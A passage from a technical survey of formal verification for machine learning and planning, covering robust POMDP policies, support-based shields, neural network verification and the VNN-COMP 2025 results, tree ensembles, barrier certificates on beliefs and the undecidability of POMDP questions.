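Jansen describes an optimization method for finding robust policies when probabilities are given as intervals. A robust policy must meet its conditions for infinitely many probability values, but checking the corners of the region that the intervals allow is enough. This leaves a finite problem with products of unknowns, which the method solves approximately through a series of easier convex problems. A separate robust verification step then checks the resulting policy, so the approximation cannot make an unsafe policy pass. Jansen called this approach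 the first for uncertain POMDPs with temporal-logic requirements, which can express goals such as "refuel before picking up the passenger".

Lexpop handles a list of models by alternating between training and checking. It trains a network on one model chosen at random and extracts a controller. PAYNT then finds the model on the list where this controller does worst, adds it to the training set, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. Each controller's worst-case value is exact for the whole list, including models not used in training. Hudák and colleagues explain that the best robust controller may have to randomize, because the problem resembles a game against an opponent who picks the model after seeing the policy. Randomizing among several classifiers protects their owner for a similar reason.

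### Shields for planning as the system runs

Some planners search ahead from the current belief at every step instead of computing a complete policy in advance. This scales well but, as Bouton and colleagues note, gives up convergence guarantees. A shield can restore a safety guarantee by removing dangerous actions before the planner considers them.

The simplest kind of shield ignores the probabilities in a belief and keeps only its support, the set of states that are still possible. A POMDP with $n$ states has at most $2^n - 1$ supports, so the shield's designer can check them all before the system starts. The designer marks every support that contains a bad state, then repeatedly marks any support from which every action might lead to a marked one, until nothing changes. In each unmarked support, the shield allows only the actions that cannot lead to a marked support. At least one such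 action always exists, so the planner cannot run out of safe actions, as it can with a barrier-function filter.

For a drone that must not meet an unseen agent, the support is the set of cells where the agent might be, and the shield blocks any move into a cell that the agent could reach at the same moment. This kind of shield is useless for the machine with the unreliable alarm, because both readings are possible whether the machine is sound or faulty. The support therefore contains both states after any run, however low the belief in a fault. A shield for this machine would need a limit on probability, so its designer would again have to calculate with beliefs.

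## How the cost of proof grows, and what the cases share

Proofs about networks, trees and beliefs all take too much computation at some size, but the relevant measure of size differs. For a neural network, it is mostly the number of ReLUs whose input can have either sign. For a belief certificate, it is the number of states and the degree of the polynomial. A POMDP with a hundred states can be too large to verify, even though some models with millions of parameters are easy to verify.

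### Undecided ReLUs

A ReLU is undecided if perturbations within ε can give its input either sign. A network with $k$ undecided ReLUs has up to $2^k$ cases to check. Li and Nguyen's tool Relusplitter produces test problems that are harder for verifiers by rewriting a network to have more undecided ReLUs while computing the same function.

The best current verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound to avoid checking most of the cases. Bound propagation carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network, and branch and bound splits the problem only where those bounds are too loose.

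For example, let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let a network compute $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ and the output $y = v - w$. The aim is to prove that $y$ stays below 0.6. Taken separately, $v$ is at most 1 and $w$ is at least 0, which gives only $y \le 1$. Linear bounds do better because they keep track of $x$. The line through the endpoints of the ReLU gives $v \le (x+1)/2$, and $w \ge \alpha(2x-1)$ holds for any slope α between 0 and 1 (here α is not the loss threshold). Together they give

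$$y \;\le\; 0.5 + \alpha + (0.5 - 2\alpha)\,x.$$

With α = 0.25, the $x$ term disappears and the bound is 0.75, which is still too high, so the verifier splits on the sign of $2x-1$. If $2x-1$ is negative, then $x \le 0.5$ and $w = 0$, and the line for $v$ over the shorter range gives $y \le (x+1)/3 \le 0.5$. If it is positive, then $x \ge 0.5$, so both ReLUs are decided and $y = x - (2x-1) = 1 - x \le 0.5$. This completes the proof with two cases instead of four, because splitting on one ReLU either decided the other or made its bound tight enough.

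The verifier α,β-CROWN improves slopes like α by gradient ascent and handles many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs.

### The 2025 competition

An annual competition compares these tools on equally expensive hardware. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours. The limit per instance was 20 seconds for sentence classification, 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 and 116 seconds for aircraft collision avoidance. The table shows how many instances the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled by finding a proof or a counterexample.

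| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 100% |
| Object recognition under camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
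| Digits and small photographs, fully connected networks | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |

Across 13 of the 16 benchmarks, the tool settled 2,318 of 2,417 instances, or 96 per cent. The people who propose benchmarks choose the difficulty, so this figure is not an estimate of how many realistic problems are solvable. For CIFAR-100, for example, they left out images that a simple form of bound propagation could already verify.

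The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. The tool settled every instance with the image generators, the largest of which has 68 million parameters, but only two thirds of the instances with CIFAR-100 networks of under four million parameters. The generators have five inputs, so their input range is easy to divide. The camera benchmark has more than 5,000 inputs, but the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, which probably leaves few ReLUs undecided.

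Tools have become much better at verifying the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. When researchers first tried to verify them, instances took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances within the time limit. Three tools also settled every instance of a benchmark that encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks. The problem is NP-hard, but NP-hardness describes the worst case as networks grow, and we can infer little from it about a particular network of moderate size.

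Some tools gave wrong answers. The organizers check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, and a wrong answer costs as many points as fifteen right ones earn. They published two counts of wrong answers, which include missing counterexamples. One requires a counterexample to violate the property exactly, and the other allows a tolerance of one millionth:

| Tool | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, with tolerance |
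|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The count without tolerance is too low because contradictory answers can both receive credit. On the 1,080 sentence instances, SobolBox gets credit for 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 647 counterexamples, so the two must have received credit for opposite answers on at least 362 instances. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, NNV gets credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so their credited answers must conflict on at least 19. That matches NNV's count of wrong answers with the tolerance.

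Most of these errors do not come from exact verification. SobolBox samples the network, and its developer calls its safety verdicts unsound. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and it probably used that method on CIFAR-100. The other tools' errors are harder to interpret. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. A tool may also correctly prove that a score never falls below zero, yet lose points because a counterexample reaches zero within the tolerance. In the longer term, the VNN-COMP organizers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

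These verifiers should also help with ensembles. The experiments on randomized attacks and voting networks used Z3, Gurobi or Marabou. The newer tools accept a soft-voting ensemble merged into one network. They also accept queries about whether one perturbation fools several networks at once, because the competition's format allows properties that join inequalities with *and* and *or*. The published size limits for ensembles therefore probably understate what is now possible.

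### Copies of networks and combinations of leaves

For three attacks, four images and three classifiers, Gross and colleagues' encoding contains 36 copies of a network. If each copy has ten undecided ReLUs, the problem contains 360 of them. It also has 36 variables that record whether a classifier errs, so the worst case is $2^{396}$ combinations.

Each of the 28 queries about individual images has at most $2^{30}$ combinations. A fifth image would add nine copies to the single problem and multiply its maximum number of combinations by $2^{99}$, but it would add only seven separate queries.

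In tree ensembles, combinations of leaves make robustness hard to prove, even when the trees are shallow. Calzavara and colleagues note that other researchers extended the hardness result to ensembles whose trees each make only one comparison. The difficulty there again comes from dividing a shared perturbation budget, so it disappears in the maximum norm.

### The size of a belief certificate

The search for a belief certificate uses one step condition for each combination of action, reading and step, so it does not have to list observation sequences. The teaching trial, with 16 actions, two readings and 16 steps, has 16 × 2 × 16 = 512 step conditions, compared with $32^{16}$, or about $10^{24}$, sequences of actions and readings. The computation goes into proving each condition.

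A belief over $n$ states has $n-1$ free entries, because the last follows from the others. Suppose the certificate is a separate polynomial of degree $d$ for each time step, so that the step condition can have degree $2d$. To write a polynomial of that degree as a sum of squares, the solver needs a matrix with one row for every product of variables of degree at most $d$. The number of such products of $n-1$ variables is

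$$\binom{n-1+d}{d}.$$

The number of rows is therefore:

| States | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 136 | 3,876 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 4,421,275 |

A matrix with 136 rows has 9,316 distinct entries, which is routine for a semidefinite solver. One with 3,876 rows has 7.5 million, which is already very demanding. Storing the largest matrix in the table would take about 78 terabytes. The terms that restrict the proof to genuine beliefs need additional matrices. For 16 states at degree 4, these are sixteen matrices with 816 rows each.

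For a fixed degree $d$, the number of rows grows roughly as $n^d/d!$ in the number of states $n$, so doubling $n$ multiplies the rows by about four at degree 2 and sixteen at degree 4. This growth is polynomial, but nobody knows in advance what degree a system needs.

Using weights instead of beliefs could avoid part of this computation. The weight of a state is the joint probability of being in it and of having made the observations so far. Weights are proportional to beliefs, but updating them requires no division. If $B$ contains only terms of the same degree, rescaling the weights does not change its sign, so the barrier argument still works. The step condition then has degree $d$ instead of $2d$, and for even $d$ the matrix has $\binom{n-1+d/2}{d/2}$ rows. For 100 states at degree 4, the matrix has 5,050 rows instead of 4,421,275.

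The machine whose alarm is right 80 per cent of the time shows that this can work. Let $w_1$ be the weight of "faulty" and $w_2$ that of "sound". An alarm multiplies them by 0.8 and 0.2, and a silence by 0.2 and 0.8. To prove that the belief in a fault is at most 0.5 after one reading, take

$$B(0,w) = 0.8\,w_1 - 0.2\,w_2, \qquad B(1,w) = w_1 - w_2.$$

After an alarm, $B$ is unchanged. After a silence, it becomes $0.2w_1 - 0.8w_2$, which is at most $0.8w_1 - 0.2w_2$ when the weights are non-negative. At the start, with weights 0.1 and 0.9, $B$ is −0.1. All the conditions are linear and need no sum of squares. The two kinds of certificate are not equivalent, and a degree that is high enough for one may be too low for the other.

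### Diagonal dominance and sparsity

In the teaching trial, Ahmadi and colleagues used the stricter matrix condition, called diagonal dominance. It compares each diagonal entry with the rest of its row through linear inequalities, so a linear program can replace the semidefinite one. Linear solvers handle much larger problems, but the matrix still has the same number of entries, so a problem with 100 states at degree 4 remains impossible.

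What this gives up is visible in the alarm machine. Straight-line certificates can prove any λ above 0.308 for one reading, starting from a belief of 0.1. At that limit, the condition for an alarm is that $0.6(b-0.1)^2$ is non-negative, and its matrix for the list $(1, b)$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.006 & -0.06 \\ -0.06 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The expression is a square, but the first row fails the test because 0.006 is less than 0.06. If the certificate must be a straight line and the only extra term is a constant multiple of $b(1-b)$, diagonal dominance can prove only values of λ above 0.4. Near that limit the certificate is close to $B(0,b) = b - 0.1$ and $B(1,b) = 0.25(b-0.4)$, and with these two functions the alarm condition reduces to $0.6b^2 \ge 0$.

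If the problem is sparse, meaning that each variable appears in products with only a few others, several small matrices could replace one large one. The small matrix for a group of five variables and a certificate of degree 4 has 126 rows. Ahmadi and colleagues list chordal sparsity, a method of this kind, as future work.

Bayes' rule makes the method difficult to use. The rule's denominator includes a variable for every state that could produce the observation, and clearing the denominator multiplies all those variables together. The method is therefore most promising when each observation rules out nearly all states, or when the program uses weights instead of beliefs. A program that allows only products within small groups of variables may also miss a certificate that needs other products.

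### Which POMDP questions are undecidable

The theoretical limits depend on the exact question. In this table, τ is a whole number no larger than the length of the model's description, and the starting belief is known.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Can some policy reach a target at any time with probability above a threshold? | undecidable |
| Does the belief in danger stay at or below λ for ever, whatever the actions and readings? | undecidable |
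| Can some policy earn an expected reward above a threshold within τ steps? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is the belief in danger at most λ at time τ, whatever the actions and readings? | coNP-complete |
| Can some policy avoid the bad states for ever with certainty? | decidable in exponential time |

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the question about reaching a target is undecidable, so the upper and lower bounds from a model checker may never meet. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the PSPACE result in 1987. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and its hardest problems are probably harder than those in NP. A policy has to plan for every possible reading, so writing one down can take exponential space even when τ is small.

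Ahmadi and colleagues also mistakenly claim that the reward bound is undecidable at a fixed time. Checking the belief bound at time τ is probably even easier than the PSPACE problem. A single sequence of τ actions and readings is enough to show that a system is unsafe, and Bayes' rule gives a quick way to check it, so the search for a violation is in NP.

A reduction from 3-SAT shows that finding the sequence is still NP-hard. Let the hidden state record one of $m$ clauses, drawn at random, and whether that clause has been satisfied yet. At step $i$, the action sets variable $i$ to true or false, and the sensor gives no information. After the last variable, the belief in "satisfied" equals the share of clauses that the chosen values satisfy. This share exceeds $1 - 1/m$ exactly when the values satisfy the whole formula. If "satisfied" is the unsafe condition and the belief in it must not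 exceed $1 - 1/m$, any action sequence that violates this bound gives a solution to the formula.

Undecidability also means that some safe POMDPs have no polynomial barrier certificate of any degree, with rational coefficients, that guarantees safety over all time. If every safe POMDP had one, a computer could try longer and longer sequences in search of a violation while also listing all such polynomials and checking each one, which is possible in principle for polynomial inequalities. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the computer could decide whether any given POMDP is safe.

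### The cases side by side

The methods differ in what a proof covers and in what a user learns when the search for one fails. The table lists the sizes of the largest published instances described above, including ones whose proofs have faults.

| Method | Proof covers | Sound and complete? | Largest instance | If no proof is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check of a network | every input within ε | both, in real arithmetic | 68 million parameters with five inputs; 384 ReLUs for voting ensembles | a counterexample settles the case, a timeout settles nothing |
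| Joint check of randomized attacks | every mix of $m$ attacks within ε | both, if $m$ is at least the number of classifiers | three networks, four 9×9 images, 30 attacks | an attack settles the case, a timeout settles nothing |
| Weighted vote of certified networks | every input within ε | sound only | seven networks | the vote may still be robust |
| Randomized smoothing | every perturbation shorter than the radius | sound up to a chosen error probability | ten networks | more noisy copies may give a certificate |
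| Exact check of ordinary trees | every input within ε | both | 150 trees of depth 10 | a counterexample settles the case, a timeout settles nothing |
| Check of large-spread trees | every input within ε | both, unless the tool rounds the costs | 125 trees | an attack exists |
| Barrier certificate on beliefs | every sequence of readings, for one policy or all | sound if the conditions are correct; incomplete at any fixed degree | 16 states at degree 2, with faulty conditions | a higher degree may work |
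| Run-time barrier function | every next reading, from the current belief | sound while a safe action exists and the belief is right | more than 10,000 numbers in the belief | the robot has no approved action |
| Belief exploration | every policy that uses only observations | sound bounds that may never meet | about 200,000 states | a lower bound above the threshold proves danger; otherwise the case stays open |

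The instance sizes are not comparable between rows. For example, a run-time filter can handle a belief with 10,000 numbers because it checks only the current belief.

### What the remedies cost

Decomposition, relaxation and training for easy verification recur across these methods. Decomposition takes the least computation when the parts do not interact. Once the owner's odds are fixed, errors on different images add up, so handling each image separately gives the same result as handling them together. Large-spread trees can also be handled separately because attacks on different trees use different features. When parts do interact, the proof needs a condition that links them. The cascades of certified networks and the barrier certificates split by region lacked such a condition, and both produced false guarantees.

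Adding the missing link brings back some of the computation. A certificate split into 20 regions may require checking 400 pairs of regions for each observation and time step, compared with 20 conditions in the faulty version.

Relaxation replaces an exact condition with an easier one that still implies safety. This can cause false alarms, and the methods differ in how easily they can recover from them. A network verifier can split undecided ReLUs until every bound is exact, so a loose relaxation slows it down but doesn't stop it from reaching a final answer. VoTE does the same with trees. Storm can refine its grid of beliefs, but isn't guaranteed to finish. A barrier certificate is usually refined by raising its degree, which enlarges every matrix at once, whereas branch and bound adds work only where the first bound was too loose.

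Developers can make verification easier by changing how they train the model instead of how they prove its robustness. Calzavara and colleagues train tree ensembles to keep their thresholds apart, which loses some accuracy. Developers of neural networks can train with the verifier's own bounds, so that simple bound propagation later proves more inputs robust. One competition benchmark includes networks of the same design, some with ordinary training and others trained with one of two methods meant to ease verification. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this approach, and they have to choose ε in advance. A tree ensemble trained to be large-spread for ε = 0.01 may not be large-spread for ε = 0.02.

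Developers also simplify models so that verifiers can handle them. The competition's extended benchmarks include two vision transformers, a type of network used in many current image systems. Their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one type of normalization with another. After these changes and training against attacks, the two networks classify only 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. In another benchmark, a single larger network replaces a tree of small ones because the tools could not handle the switch between them. A proof about such a substitute does not cover the original, just as a proof about a finite-state controller does not cover the recurrent network it was extracted from.
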